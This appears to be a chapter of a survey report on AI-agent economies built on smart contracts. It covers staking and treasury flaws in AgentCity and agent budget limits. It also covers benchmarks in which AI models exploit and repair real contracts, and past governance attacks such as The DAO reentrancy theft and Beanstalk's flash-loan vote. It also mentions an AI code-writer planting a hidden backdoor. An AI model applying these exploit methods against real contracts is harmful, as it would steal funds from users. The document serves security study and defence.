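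Ruan and Zhang describe bribing the panel as economically irrational, but their figures don't support this. For a job worth 100,000 dollars, each of seven members stakes 14,286 dollars, and an attacker needs five of them. If each accepts a bribe equal to its stake, the attacker pays about 71,400 dollars. Elsewhere, Ruan and Zhang assume that an attacker could steal the full value of the job, which would leave a profit of about 28,600 dollars. They recommend tripling the stakes in practice, which would make this bribe unprofitable.

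A corrupt panel member might be able to empty the common treasury without the others' agreement. In the published pseudocode, the function that pays out money checks that the caller is an authorised adjudicator but doesn't count signatures, so one member's call is enough unless each authorised account itself requires several signatures.

### Stakes and the treasury

The deterrence condition from game theory requires very large stakes from the agents doing the work. Ruan and Zhang calculate that an agent would need to stake about 376,000 dollars for a task through which it could steal 100,000 dollars. The stake is this large because they expect to detect 80.5 per cent of breaches but to confiscate only a third of the stake each time. Confiscating all of it would reduce the required stake to about 124,000 dollars.

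The detection rate looks too high. It assumes that 12 per cent of agents would collude, that an honest checker notices a subtle manipulation half the time, and that only one checker has to notice. But if two approvals out of three are enough to accept a result, one objection can't block it. If two checkers have to notice, the same assumptions give a detection rate of about 41 per cent and a stake of about 740,000 dollars. Checkers that use the same model may also make the same mistakes, which Ruan and Zhang acknowledge would lower detection. In the prototype, the smallest stakes deter only thefts worth less than 10 cents.

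The treasury would also run out of money at the default settings. Ruan and Zhang give the example of an economy that handles 100 jobs a month, each worth $10,000.

| Monthly item | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Fees of 2 per cent | 20,000 |
| Treasury's half of confiscated stakes | 31,020 |
| **Total income** | **51,020** |
| Bonuses for agents with good reputations | 97,000 |
| Adjudicators, insurance and fee subsidies | 1,725 |
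| **Total spending** | **98,725** |

The treasury collects 2 per cent of each job's value but pays bonuses that average 10 per cent of agents' pay after fees. As agents behave better, the bonuses grow and the treasury confiscates less from agents' stakes. If no agent ever lost its stake, the treasury would take in only 20,000 dollars a month.

Ruan and Zhang suggest capping the bonuses, lowering the bonus rate or raising fees. Halving the bonus rate would bring spending just below 51,020 dollars, but the treasury would still need the confiscations to cover it. Paying the full bonuses from fees alone would require a fee of about 9 per cent. If the treasury cannot cover a bonus, the contract pays as much of it as it can, so agents get less than the formula specifies.

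### What AgentCity takes for granted

Ruan and Zhang claim four security properties, on condition that eight assumptions hold, and list five things they don't guarantee.

| Part of the system | Claimed property | Assumption | No guarantee of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Agents can call only the functions open to them; the three branches have separate powers | The contracts implement the separation correctly; the cryptography is sound | – |
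| Task procedure | Every task goes through every stage | Every economically significant change goes through the blockchain | Spotting software that was malicious before anyone deployed it |
| Records | Every economically significant action leaves an on-chain record | The activity logs are complete | Spotting software that gets correct results by faulty reasoning |
| Off-chain computers | – | Nobody compromises them before their results reach the blockchain | – |
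| AI models | – | Model providers are honest; the Guardian's two scoring models fail independently | Protection from a dishonest provider |
| Groups of agents | – | – | Detecting small coalitions |
| Human adjudicators | – | Enough of them are competent and act in good faith | Their competence |

The properties claimed for AgentCity all concern the contracts, the task procedure and the records. Some nearly repeat the assumptions. If every economically significant change goes through the blockchain, and the contracts separate the branches correctly, it isn't surprising that tasks can't skip a stage or that the branches have separate powers. AgentCity offers much less assurance about the models and people that use the contracts.

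The table omits the clerks because Ruan and Zhang treat them as trustworthy. Their analysis of attackers covers producers, owners, outsiders and model providers, and they leave corrupt clerks to future work. Each clerk has a list of functions it may call, which can stop the Regulator from voting but not from presenting one-sided evidence. Clerks can't legislate in the main design, but in a worked session in the appendix, the clerk that acts as Speaker drafts the plan, producers only bid for tasks, and nobody votes.

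Ruan and Zhang examine the Codifier because it could put a back door into the contracts. Automated checks look for forbidden instructions, missing access controls and departures from the approved plan, but they would miss a hidden command that runs only on a particular input. Ruan and Zhang estimate that human reviewers would catch such a command 30 to 50 per cent of the time. The checks would also miss reentrancy, the flaw that an attacker used to drain The DAO. A reviewer found this flaw in an earlier version of AgentCity's own pseudocode, in the function that returns deposits.

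Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that AgentCity has no defence if the adjudicators and most of the agents are corrupt. The agents can then pass harmful rules, and the adjudicators won't intervene. The adjudicators could even amend the foundational contracts to remove any remaining limits. Ruan and Zhang state the requirement as "at least one honest branch", but honest software wouldn't help here because it would carry out the harmful rules exactly as written.

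### An experiment without results

Ruan and Zhang preregistered 25 predictions. In the main experiment, 200 agents would work on ten projects over 200 rounds. Their instructions would make 60 per cent of them cooperative, 25 per cent self-interested and 15 per cent hostile. The researchers would do ten runs under each of four arrangements: no rules, rules in prompts only, rules in contracts, and contracts combined with stakes, rewards and adjudication. Halfway through each run, they would add 15 hostile agents, remove 20 agents with high reputations and declare one finished project defective.

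In April the experiments were still in progress, apart from a pilot with five agents and mock contracts. Ruan and Zhang left the measured costs, the stronger attacks and the full security tests to a companion paper. They don't appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

Comparing prompts with contracts would be useful, but the design partly guarantees one of the results. Ruan and Zhang predict that agents will comply more often under contracts, where the software makes some rules impossible to break. Measuring how much the agents produce would be a better test. The planned attack is also easy to detect, because five agents submit identical rankings. A program plays the adjudicators, so the experiment can't show how well people would adjudicate.

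### Enforcing budgets without a blockchain

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of agents that use too many resources. It describes a system in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The paper's contracts are sets of limits that an ordinary program enforces while the agents run.

Each contract has seven parts: the input, the required output, the tools the agent may use, its resource budget, its time limit, its success criteria and the conditions for stopping. Each success criterion has a weight, and the agent succeeds if the weights of the criteria it meets add up to at least a set threshold. For example, passing the tests might count for 0.7 and approval by a reviewer for 0.3. The agent would then need both to reach a threshold of 0.8, but passing the tests would be enough if the threshold were 0.7.

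An agent may hire other agents, but their budgets can't add up to more than its own. An agent with 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) can't get more by hiring more agents. Tokens that one hired agent leaves unused can go to another.

In Ye and Tan's largest experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 problems and another reviewed it. With contracts, the pair used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem instead of 34,606 and solved 37 problems instead of 42. The difference in problems solved could be due to chance, but the test was too small to rule out a real loss. The contracts also allowed three rounds of revision instead of six and showed the agents how much of their budget was left, so it's unclear how much of the reduction in tokens came from the token limit.

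In another experiment, three agents researched 50 topics, and their combined budgets never exceeded the total available, which Ye and Tan report as zero violations. However, one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the program stopped it. The program can count the tokens used in a model call only when the call finishes, so it can block the next call but can't stop a large one midway, and neither could a smart contract.

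### When a shared ledger helps

Ye and Tan's method suits a company that runs its own agents, because nobody else has to trust the program that enforces the limits. NetX's plans also begin with a single organisation. In another chapter of its white paper, *VII. The Agent Enterprise Economy*, the on-chain "treaty" between enterprises appears only at the second stage, when they start to share agents.

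*The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for a blockchain-based economy of agents, lists three benefits of a blockchain: anyone can join, agents can settle payments without trusting an intermediary, and machines can make very small payments to one another. AgentCity largely lacks open entry because its Registrar has to admit each agent and link it to a human owner.

Ruan and Zhang put more weight on transparency. In their example, 50 pieces of software have 150 connections between them, and an auditor needs five minutes to check each connection, or 12.5 hours in total. If half the software belongs to another company, the auditor can't see many of the connections. Putting every connection on a public blockchain lets the auditor see them all, but checking them still takes 12.5 hours, and competitors may be able to see which suppliers a company uses.

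An ordinary server could publish the same list, but its operator might quietly change it or show different versions to different companies. The operator can sign every entry and include a hash of the previous one, so that companies that keep and compare copies can prove it if the operator cheats. This is much cheaper than a blockchain and may be enough if the companies mainly need a reliable record.

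But signed records, unlike a smart contract, can't keep the operator from controlling the deposits. For the twenty firms with 4,000 dollars at stake, a bank or escrow service they all trusted would probably be simpler. A blockchain becomes more attractive when the agents' owners can't agree on anyone to hold the money and the contract can use on-chain data to determine who should receive it.

AgentCity gets only part of this benefit, because its human panel can amend the rules and spend the treasury's money. It also runs on a layer-2 blockchain, a cheaper network built on another blockchain such as Ethereum. Such a network usually relies on a single company's computer, called a sequencer, to order transactions. If the sequencer is down for more than half an hour, AgentCity suspends the job until a human lets it continue.

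Ruan and Zhang (2026) estimate that submitting proof of one task, moving the job forward and paying the agent would together cost at least 155,000 units of gas, about as much as seven ordinary transfers. Their paper, *AGNT2*, proposes a layer-2 network built for agents. They write that existing layer-2 networks suit payments made by people better than the frequent requests that agents send one another.

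The AgentCity experiment compares contracts with prompts and with no rules, but it won't show whether the blockchain is worth this cost because no group of agents works under the same rules on an ordinary server.

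## Security tests: AI agents attacking and repairing contracts

AgentCity's guarantees hold only if its contracts contain no exploitable mistakes, and a reviewer found one in its draft code. The agents working under such contracts may also be skilled programmers. An agent that broke into the twenty firms' contract could take the other agents' stakes and recover its own, so the threat of slashing would no longer deter it. Several research groups have tested whether AI agents can break into contracts, mostly by giving them copies of contracts that real attackers had robbed.

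### Contracts that attackers had already robbed

Winnie Xiao, Cole Killian and colleagues built one such test, SCONE-bench, in a project run by Anthropic and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They describe it in *Smart contracts*, which Anthropic published in late 2025. The test contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, an agent got the source code, a private copy of the blockchain, and an hour to write a program that exploited the contract for profit. Each model had eight tries. Together, ten models broke 207 contracts (51 per cent) and took about 550 million dollars in the simulation.

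People often publish accounts of such attacks, so a model might remember one from its training data. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked separately at contracts that attackers robbed after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together broke 19 of these, or 56 per cent, and could have taken up to 4.6 million dollars. This rate is no lower than the rate for the whole set, so memory doesn't seem to explain most of the success. Two contracts accounted for 92 per cent of the money, so the dollar figure is a poor guide to how many contracts are at risk.

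A test in early 2026 gave a very different result. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) set five agents to attack copies of contracts from 22 thefts that had happened since mid-February. Each of the 110 attempts had a six-hour limit, and none made a profit. In a separate test, the best agent found the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that Peng and colleagues could grade, so the agents seem to have had more trouble carrying out attacks than finding flaws.

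This result is hard to reconcile with SCONE-bench, where the older Opus 4.5 broke 13 of 20 recent contracts. Agents there had eight tries, a million units of currency to start with, and a program that found the best way to exchange one token for another. Agents in the later test had to prepare the tokens for the attack themselves. These differences may explain part of the gap.

Newer models have since overtaken the result. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports on an updated SCONE-bench with 12 thefts from after 1 January 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release, broke all 12 contracts and took $35 million in the simulation. Cheng and colleagues calculate that the amount taken by Anthropic's recent models had been doubling every 0.7 months. This growth can't continue for long in this test, because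 a model that already breaks every contract can improve only by taking more from each one. The research group Epoch AI also considers Mythos Preview a big jump in the ability to exploit weaknesses in code.

All these researchers told the agents to attack, so the results show what the agents can do, but not how often an agent assigned to buy data would try it. Developers also restrict some uses. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Mythos 5.1 matches or beats Mythos 5 across the company's internal cybersecurity tests, but only vetted users can get it. Fable 5.1, the version for everyone else, is the same model with stricter safeguards. It still lets any user search source code for flaws, which both auditors and thieves need to do.

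### A search for new flaws

Every contract in these tests had a flaw that somebody had already exploited, so the success rates don't show how many ordinary contracts an agent could break.

Xiao and colleagues started with the 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain, Binance Smart Chain, over six months of 2025. They selected 2,849 contracts for actively traded tokens, each with published source code, at least 1,000 dollars available for trading and no known flaws. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each examined every contract once, in simulation. Both found two new flaws, together worth 3,694 dollars. GPT-5's search cost 3,476 dollars, or 1.22 dollars per contract, which would have left an average profit of 109 dollars per flaw.

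Two flaws in 2,849 contracts is about one in 1,400, but at 1.22 dollars per contract, attackers can afford to examine a great many. Suppose the twenty firms' contract had the same chance of containing a flaw, and that the flaw would let an attacker take all 4,000 dollars in stakes. Examining the contract would then bring in 2.81 dollars on average, more than twice what it cost, so the contract could be a worthwhile target. Its developers may have been more careful than most, which would lower the odds of a flaw, but models have also improved since GPT-5.

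The two discoveries did not lead to repairs. The developers of one contract didn't reply, but an independent volunteer recovered the money and returned it to its owners. Xiao and colleagues found no way to contact the developer of the other contract, and a real attacker found the same flaw four days later and took about 1,000 dollars. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026), a paper on defending contracts against AI attackers, describes the difficulty of contacting contract owners as a general problem, because they may use pseudonyms and give no address for reports.

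### Can agents repair what they can break?

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested both attack and repair in *CyberChainBench*. They collected 541 real incidents from 2020 to 2026 on nine blockchains and gave agents three tasks.

| Task | What the agent knew about the flaw | How the researchers scored it | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Nothing | Correct only if the agent named both the faulty function and the type of flaw | 37.5% |
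| Exploitation | The faulty function and the type of flaw | Profit as a share of the real attacker's, up to 100% | 43.7% |
| Repair | The same, plus the record of the real attack | Correct only if the attack failed and past legitimate transactions still worked | 23.4% |

GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding program Codex, got all three scores. Its attacks cost an average of 2.39 dollars per contract. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.6 per cent on exploitation at 37 cents per contract, so an attacker wouldn't need the most expensive model. For the older GPT-5.2, the paper gives a repair score of 24.5 per cent in one place and 17.5 per cent in another.

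Some of these attacks were probably in the models' training data. Huang and colleagues treat attacks from 2025 onwards as new to the models. Opus 4.7's detection score fell from 36.3 per cent on older attacks to 20.9 per cent on the newer ones, while its exploitation score fell only from 44.9 to 38.8 per cent. But Cheng and colleagues used a cutoff of January 2026 for a group of models that included Opus 4.7, so its training data may cover some of the attacks that Huang and colleagues treat as new.

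The attack score of 43.7 and the repair score of 23.4 measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that repair is about twice as hard. An agent that took half of the original profit got half a point, while a repair that stopped the attack but broke one legitimate transaction got nothing. Huang and colleagues also used different sets of contracts, with 200 cases for attacks and 94 for repairs.

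Other tests suggest the opposite. Peng and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 repaired 90.2 per cent of the flaws in EVMbench when it was told what was broken. OpenAI built EVMbench with the companies Paradigm and OtterSec from flaws that human auditors had reported, but the security company OpenZeppelin (2026) found that at least four of the supposedly serious ones could not be exploited in practice. On ordinary software, *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found that Codex repaired 90 per cent of known flaws and exploited 32.5 per cent, while Claude Code repaired 87.5 per cent and exploited 57.5 per cent.

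One reason for the disagreement may be how much a repair has to preserve. EVMbench used each project's existing tests to check that the repaired code still worked, whereas CyberChainBench replayed transactions that real users had made. Many repairs failed the replay. GPT-5.5 stopped the attack in 47.9 per cent of cases, but about half of those repairs broke something legitimate. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 98.9 per cent of attacks, but it stopped the attack and passed the replay in only 1.1 per cent of cases. A repair can easily stop an attack by making the contract refuse everyone. If the twenty firms' contract were repaired this way, nobody could cheat, but none of the firms would get any data.

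### When nobody can install the repair

A repair helps only if someone can install it. Only 153 of the 541 incidents in CyberChainBench involved upgradeable contracts, whose code can be replaced. In the other 388, or 72 per cent, the faulty code was permanent.

A company can repair a flaw in its website, perhaps within hours, but the users of a contract that can't be changed can only try to withdraw their money before an attacker takes it, as they would if its cryptography failed. The twenty firms would be in a worse position, because a stake deters cheating only if its owner can't withdraw it at will. Until the rules let them withdraw, the honest agents would have to leave their money in a contract that everyone knew was flawed.

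Code that can't be changed also has to withstand future models. A contract may survive every attack that the models of 2026 can find and still hold the same stakes under the same code when better models come out. So even if agents are equally good at attack and repair, each improvement helps attackers but not the users of an unchangeable contract. Upgrades and emergency freezes would help, but they give somebody power over rules that nobody was supposed to control.

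### Checking contracts before release

Defenders have an important advantage because they go first. Developers can run the same models that attackers use on a contract before it holds any money, while the code is still easy to change. An attacker using those models would then find few flaws that the developers hadn't already fixed.

Mohamad Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* (November 2026) reports how well recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, find bugs in smart contracts. His company, Dedaub, had a range of agents audit the code from eight audits that its staff had completed without AI. In the six audits of contracts written in Solidity, the usual language on Ethereum, the median agent found 45 per cent of the serious bugs that the human auditors had reported, up from 23 per cent in June. All the agents together found 73 per cent, up from 59.

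They did better on the worst bugs. Across all eight audits, the results were:

| Severity | Bugs the human auditors reported | Bugs at least one agent found |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 6 |
| High | 14 | 11 |
| Medium | 39 | 15 |

The agents also found 16 serious but non-critical bugs that the auditors had missed. A single prompt to a leading model cost about $13 to $22 per 10,000 lines of code, and the most elaborate system cost about $756. Releasing a contract without such a check is hard to justify at those prices.

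Mansouri still thinks AI agents shouldn't audit contracts on their own. Dedaub sells audits, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument is sound. An attacker needs only one serious flaw, in any contract, while an auditor has to find every serious flaw in a particular contract. If a contract has five serious flaws and the agents have an independent 73 per cent chance of finding each one, they will find all five only 21 per cent of the time.

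The improvement since June also shows a risk for contracts that can't be changed after release. Of the 22 serious bugs in the Solidity audits, the agents together found 13 in June and 16 four months later, so the newer agents found at least three that June's agents had missed. If a developer had relied on June's agents before releasing such a contract, an attacker could have found those three bugs in the autumn, and the developer could not have fixed them.

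### What a proof of the query limit covers

Formal verification can prove that a contract has none of the kinds of bug its specification rules out, which no search for bugs, however thorough, can do. A program called a proof checker can confirm every step of the proof.

Take Rule A, the limit of 50 queries an hour. The property to prove is that, for every address *a* and every hour *h*,

permits(a, h) ≤ 50

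The proof starts before anyone calls the contract, when every count is 0 and the limit holds. Only one function can raise a count, and it adds 1 only after checking that the count is below 50, so it can never take the count past 50. A call that fails changes nothing. If the limit holds before a call, it therefore also holds afterwards, so no sequence of calls can break it, whichever agents make them.

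Real contracts have many more functions, and proving things about them used to take specialists a long time. AI models now write machine-checked proofs at a scale that would have been impractical for people, which may make formal verification routine. The firms have little need to trust the model that wrote a proof, because the checker will reject any wrong step. They do have to trust the checker and its description of how Ethereum runs code. Above all, they have to read the property being proved and decide whether it is the one they want.

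A contract that never issues a permit also satisfies the formula above. To rule that out, the firms need a second property, that an admitted agent with a count below 50 gets a permit when it asks and pays the fee. Neither property covers the stakes, so a thief could empty the contract without anyone exceeding the limit. The firms would need a third property that specifies exactly when money may leave. The proof also covers only the contract, so someone could still get around Rule A off-chain, for example by registering one firm twice.

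The incidents in CyberChainBench give a rough idea of what proofs could prevent. Errors in a contract's own arithmetic or records caused 32 per cent of them, and functions that the wrong callers could use caused another 18 per cent. Proofs seem well suited to preventing both. But in 23 per cent, the contract relied on a price that the attacker could briefly distort. A developer might have proved that such a contract always pays out according to the price it reads, and the proof would have remained correct during the theft without preventing it. Mansouri likewise found that the medium-severity bugs AI still misses tend to be in business logic, accounting and the specification itself.

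Rule A also has a specification problem. The contract counts queries by the clock hour, so an agent can make 50 queries at 10:59 and another 50 at 11:00. If all twenty agents do this, 2,000 queries reach the service within two minutes, although it can answer only 1,000 an hour. Each agent's hourly count stays at 50 and the proof remains valid, but the rule fails to do what the firms wanted. They should have asked for at most 50 queries in any sixty minutes. The contract would then have to store the times of each agent's last 50 permits and issue a new one only if the oldest was more than an hour old. This is easy enough to write and prove before release, but afterwards the firms would need someone with the power to replace the code.

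## Observation of deployed contracts: who changes the rules, and how

Developers who release a contract have to decide whether anyone should be able to replace its code. They have faced this choice since Ethereum launched, and the blockchain publicly records what followed. Nearly all the evidence concerns human users, but AI agents would use the same kinds of contract.

### The DAO

The DAO was an Ethereum investment fund with no managers. In spring 2016 it sold voting tokens for 11.5 million ether, which was nearly 14 per cent of all ether in existence and worth more than 150 million dollars. Token holders were to vote on which projects to fund. A holder who disliked the fund's direction could leave through a "split", which moved their share into a new fund called a child DAO.

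The split function moved the holder's share to the child DAO, sent the holder any reward due, and then set the holder's balance to zero. On Ethereum, sending ether to a contract runs that contract's code. The attacker collected the reward with a contract that called the split function again before the first call had reached its last step. The balance was still intact, so the second call moved the same share again. With a share of 100 ether, twenty nested calls would move 2,000 ether before any of them set the balance to zero. Setting the balance to zero first would have prevented the theft.

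On 17 June the attacker took 3.6 million ether this way, nearly a third of the fund. That ether was worth over 60 million dollars before the news and about 50 million after the price fell.

The DAO's investors clearly intended each holder to withdraw their share only once, but the code contained no such condition. The DAO's published terms stated that the code prevailed over any explanation of it in words. In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that this made the ether a legitimate reward. The letter's digital signature was invalid.

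A developer had publicly described this type of bug on 9 June, and by 14 June programmers had proposed fixes. Those fixes were waiting for the token holders' approval when the attacker struck.

The attacker couldn't withdraw the stolen ether at first, because The DAO's rules locked money in a child DAO for about four weeks. Volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether to safety. Meanwhile, Ethereum's users argued about whether to reverse the theft. In a hasty online vote, counted by ether held, 87 per cent was in favour, but the voters held only 5.5 per cent of all ether, and a quarter of the votes in favour came from one address. On 20 July most of the network switched to new software that moved the money, without the attacker's signature, to a contract from which The DAO's investors could withdraw it.

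Some users refused the new software and kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. They argued that if users can reverse one outcome they dislike, no contract is final. Their chain had far less computing power behind it, which made it cheaper to attack, as Budish's argument about the cost of attacks would predict. Attackers later rented or assembled enough computing power to rewrite its recent blocks several times, and one such attack in August 2020 took an estimated 5.6 million dollars.

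Nobody edited The DAO's code. An "immutable" contract is therefore one that its participants cannot change, but the network's users can override it if enough of them agree, which they seldom do. The DAO's investors were lucky that the money was stuck for four weeks and that the fund held so much of the currency. In November 2017, a user accidentally destroyed a contract that hundreds of wallets made by the company Parity depended on, freezing more than 500,000 ether. Proposals to recover the ether by changing Ethereum's software failed.

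### Replacing code that nobody can edit

Developers who don't want to depend on a hard fork can write the contract so that its rules can be changed. The usual method is to split it into two contracts. Users call the first, a proxy, which has a fixed address and holds the money and the records. The proxy also stores the address of the second contract, which contains the rules. When called, the proxy runs the second contract's code on the proxy's own money and records. To change the rules, somebody with permission replaces the stored address with the address of a new contract, and the next call runs the new contract's code.

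The proxy and the rules can overwrite each other's data because they share the same numbered storage slots. If the proxy stores the address of the rules in slot 0, and the rules use slot 0 to count queries, then counting a query overwrites the address. Common standards avoid this by storing the address in a slot whose number comes from a hash.

A proxy would let the twenty firms close the clock-hour loophole in their query limit, but they would have to decide who may replace the contract address it forwards calls to.

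A single key allows the fastest changes, but one thief or dishonest employee could rewrite all the rules. Most projects that hold a lot of money therefore require several signatures. If *k* of *n* signers must agree, an attacker needs *k* keys to change the rules, while *n* − *k* + 1 lost keys or unwilling signers are enough to block a repair. The last column below assumes that each signer independently has an 80 per cent chance of answering within an hour.

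| Signatures required | Keys an attacker needs | Missing signers that block a repair | Chance of acting within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 94% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 33% |
| 9 of 12 | 9 | 4 | 79% |

DAOs usually give the power to change the rules to token holders instead. A holder with enough tokens or sponsors submits a proposal, and others vote in proportion to their tokens. The proposal passes if it wins a majority and enough tokens are voted (the quorum). Many holders delegate their votes to someone who follows the debates.

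A timelock can follow either method. It holds an approved change in a public queue for a fixed period, during which anyone can inspect the code. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, stress that a delay by itself stops nothing. Somebody must notice the problem and have the authority to cancel the change. (Users who can withdraw their money in time have another remedy.)

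The delay also applies to good changes. In September 2021, token holders of the lending service Compound approved a faulty upgrade, and the contract began handing out far too many of Compound's tokens. No one could switch the distribution off. The fix had to go through the same process as the upgrade, which took about a week.

### How many contracts can change

Few contracts are upgradeable. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) examined 44 million contracts and classified 3 per cent as upgradeable proxies. Many other proxies exist only to save money, because a short contract that forwards calls to shared code is cheaper to deploy than another copy of that code. In a sample of 385 proxies, *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) found that 32.2 per cent were built for upgrades and the rest only forwarded calls.

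Counts of upgradeable contracts depend heavily on the detection method. Meisami (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Upgradeable Smart Contract Patterns*, rechecked contracts that an existing tool had flagged as upgradeable proxies and found that about 70 per cent were false alarms.

A share of 3 per cent also understates how much upgrades matter, because most contracts hold little or nothing. In CyberChainBench, 28 per cent of the attacks involved upgradeable contracts. Developers may be more likely to make valuable contracts upgradeable, or upgradeable contracts may be easier to attack. The first explanation seems more likely, but these figures aren't enough to confirm it.

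Owners rarely upgrade their contracts. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) identified 830,387 upgradeable contracts on Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain, of which about 10 per cent had ever been upgraded. Many contracts share code, so a single replacement can change the rules for thousands of users. The Parity accident did this by destroying the shared code.

The power to upgrade a contract can also pass to a new owner. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (2024) found 334 contracts whose upgrades came from different owners. Even if an agent checks who holds the upgrade key when it locks up its stake, someone else may hold it later.

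### How few people hold the votes

Token votes may be no more democratic in practice than control by a handful of keyholders. Madhwal and colleagues studied 54 DAOs in October 2026 and had data on individual delegates for 52. In the median DAO, the largest delegate held about 42 per cent of the delegated votes, and the ten largest held about 98 per cent. Two delegates together typically held at least half. In 24 of the 38 DAOs with a reachable quorum, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone.

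These figures describe what large delegates could do. Meeting a quorum doesn't guarantee a majority, and Madhwal and colleagues found no evidence either way about whether the delegates coordinate. But small holders give them little opposition. In the median DAO, recent votes drew only 4.3 per cent of all tokens.

Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, found similar concentration in a different sample of 48 large DAOs. In 39 of them, the top ten holders had more than half the voting power. They trace part of this concentration to safeguards against hostile takeovers. They cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs, in which ten attackers had bought enough tokens to win a vote and take the treasury. Some DAOs guard against this by letting people vote only with tokens they have locked up, for as long as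 four years in the case of the exchange Curve. Pahari and colleagues know of no such attack on a DAO with this rule. But holders dislike locking up their money, so many hand their tokens to an intermediary, which locks them, keeps the votes and gives the holder a tradable substitute. One such intermediary, Convex, now has 53 per cent of the voting power in Curve.

Delegation can also hide who is in charge. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) examined the exchange Uniswap and concluded that the venture capital firm a16z, an early investor, kept effective control partly through affiliated delegates who voted the same way. A small token holder who chose an apparently independent delegate might have been increasing a16z's influence.

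Nobody seems to have measured the concentration of keys as thoroughly. A blockchain shows how many signatures a contract requires, but five keys may belong to five companies or to one person with five devices.

### Two takeovers

Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital dollar, had an emergency procedure that let a proposal take effect at once if it was at least a day old and had two thirds of the votes. Votes depended on how much a user had deposited. In April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal to send Beanstalk's funds to the attacker's own account, and waited a day. The attacker then took out a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction or the network undoes the entire transaction. The attacker used about a billion dollars in borrowed money to make a deposit and win the vote, then carried out the proposal, emptied the funds and repaid the loan, all in one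 transaction. Beanstalk lost about 182 million dollars, and the attacker kept roughly 80 million.

Every step complied with the voting rules. The attack would have failed if the rules had counted only what each account held in an earlier block, because a flash loan can't last from one block to the next. The proposal had been public for a day, but nobody acted on it.

In May 2023, an attacker took control of the governance of Tornado Cash, a privacy service then under US sanctions. The attacker submitted a proposal that supposedly worked like an earlier one voters had approved, but it contained an extra function that let the attacker destroy the proposal's code. After the proposal passed, the attacker used this function and deployed different code at the same address. The governance contract ran the new code, which gave the attacker about 1.2 million votes, against roughly 700,000 legitimate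 ones.

The attacker replaced the code at the address that voters had approved. Recording the code's hash at the start of the vote and checking it before execution would have exposed the switch. Ethereum restricted self-destruction in 2024, so this method no longer works. The attacker took some of the governance tokens, then proposed handing control back, and the proposal passed.

The attacker never reached the money in the service's main deposit pools because no vote could change the pools' code. For the same reason, nobody could repair the weak cryptography that the Ethereum Foundation warned about in December 2026.

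These cases show that if nobody can change a rule, its mistakes are permanent, but if somebody can, the rule binds the participants only as long as the people with that power leave it unchanged. Thieves then have a reason to seek that power.

### Emergency powers in 2025 and 2026

Some networks can intervene faster than with a hard fork like the one in 2016. On 22 May 2025, an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. According to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*, the attacker had moved about $61 million to Ethereum before Sui's validators froze the other $162 million by refusing to process transactions from the attacker's addresses.

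After the freeze, the Sui Foundation, which supports the network, asked validators to vote on new software that would let a designated address act as each of the attacker's two accounts for one specified transaction. Votes were weighted by stake, and the foundation excluded its own. Validators with 90.9 per cent of the stake voted yes, and the vote ended after two days. The money went to a wallet that required four of six keys. Cetus, the foundation and the security firm OtterSec each held two keys, so any two of them could move the money.

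Jakobson noted in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* that the vote recalled The DAO. But it went much faster, and the validators restricted the new power to two transactions. An agent with a stake on Sui might find this reassuring because its money is safer from thieves, or alarming because validators have shown that they can move money without the owner's key.

Arbitrum, a layer-2 network on top of Ethereum, gives this kind of power to a council. Nine of its twelve members can replace the network's core contracts immediately. In April 2026, thieves stole $292 million from Kelp DAO, and about $71 million of it reached an Arbitrum address (The Block, *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit*, 2026). According to the council's public notice, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council replaced the contract that passes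 messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum with a version that could impersonate any sender, used it to send 30,765 ether from the thieves' address to a frozen one, and restored the old version, all in a single operation.

Most users who replied to the notice approved, but several asked what would stop the council from doing it again in a less clear case. One of them, Robby Greenfield, pointed out that the power to impersonate any address isn't limited to recovering stolen money. Another noted that no published criteria governed its use.

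The council used the same method again on 30 October 2026, when it seized 8,425 ether and 74.5 million of Arbitrum's own tokens (Basis Desk, *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds*, 2026). The day before, thieves had moved about 6.36 billion dollars out of the exchange Binance in roughly 20 minutes (Martin, *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*, 2026). The seized funds were then worth about 31 million dollars, or half a per cent of the theft.

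Tether and Circle each issue a digital dollar and can block any address from using it. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that they froze far more, about 1.8 billion dollars within 40 minutes. The thieves still had about 2.4 billion dollars in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer that could freeze them. A group of agents that keeps its stakes in one of these digital dollars therefore also depends on the issuer, even if nobody can change the contract that holds the stakes.

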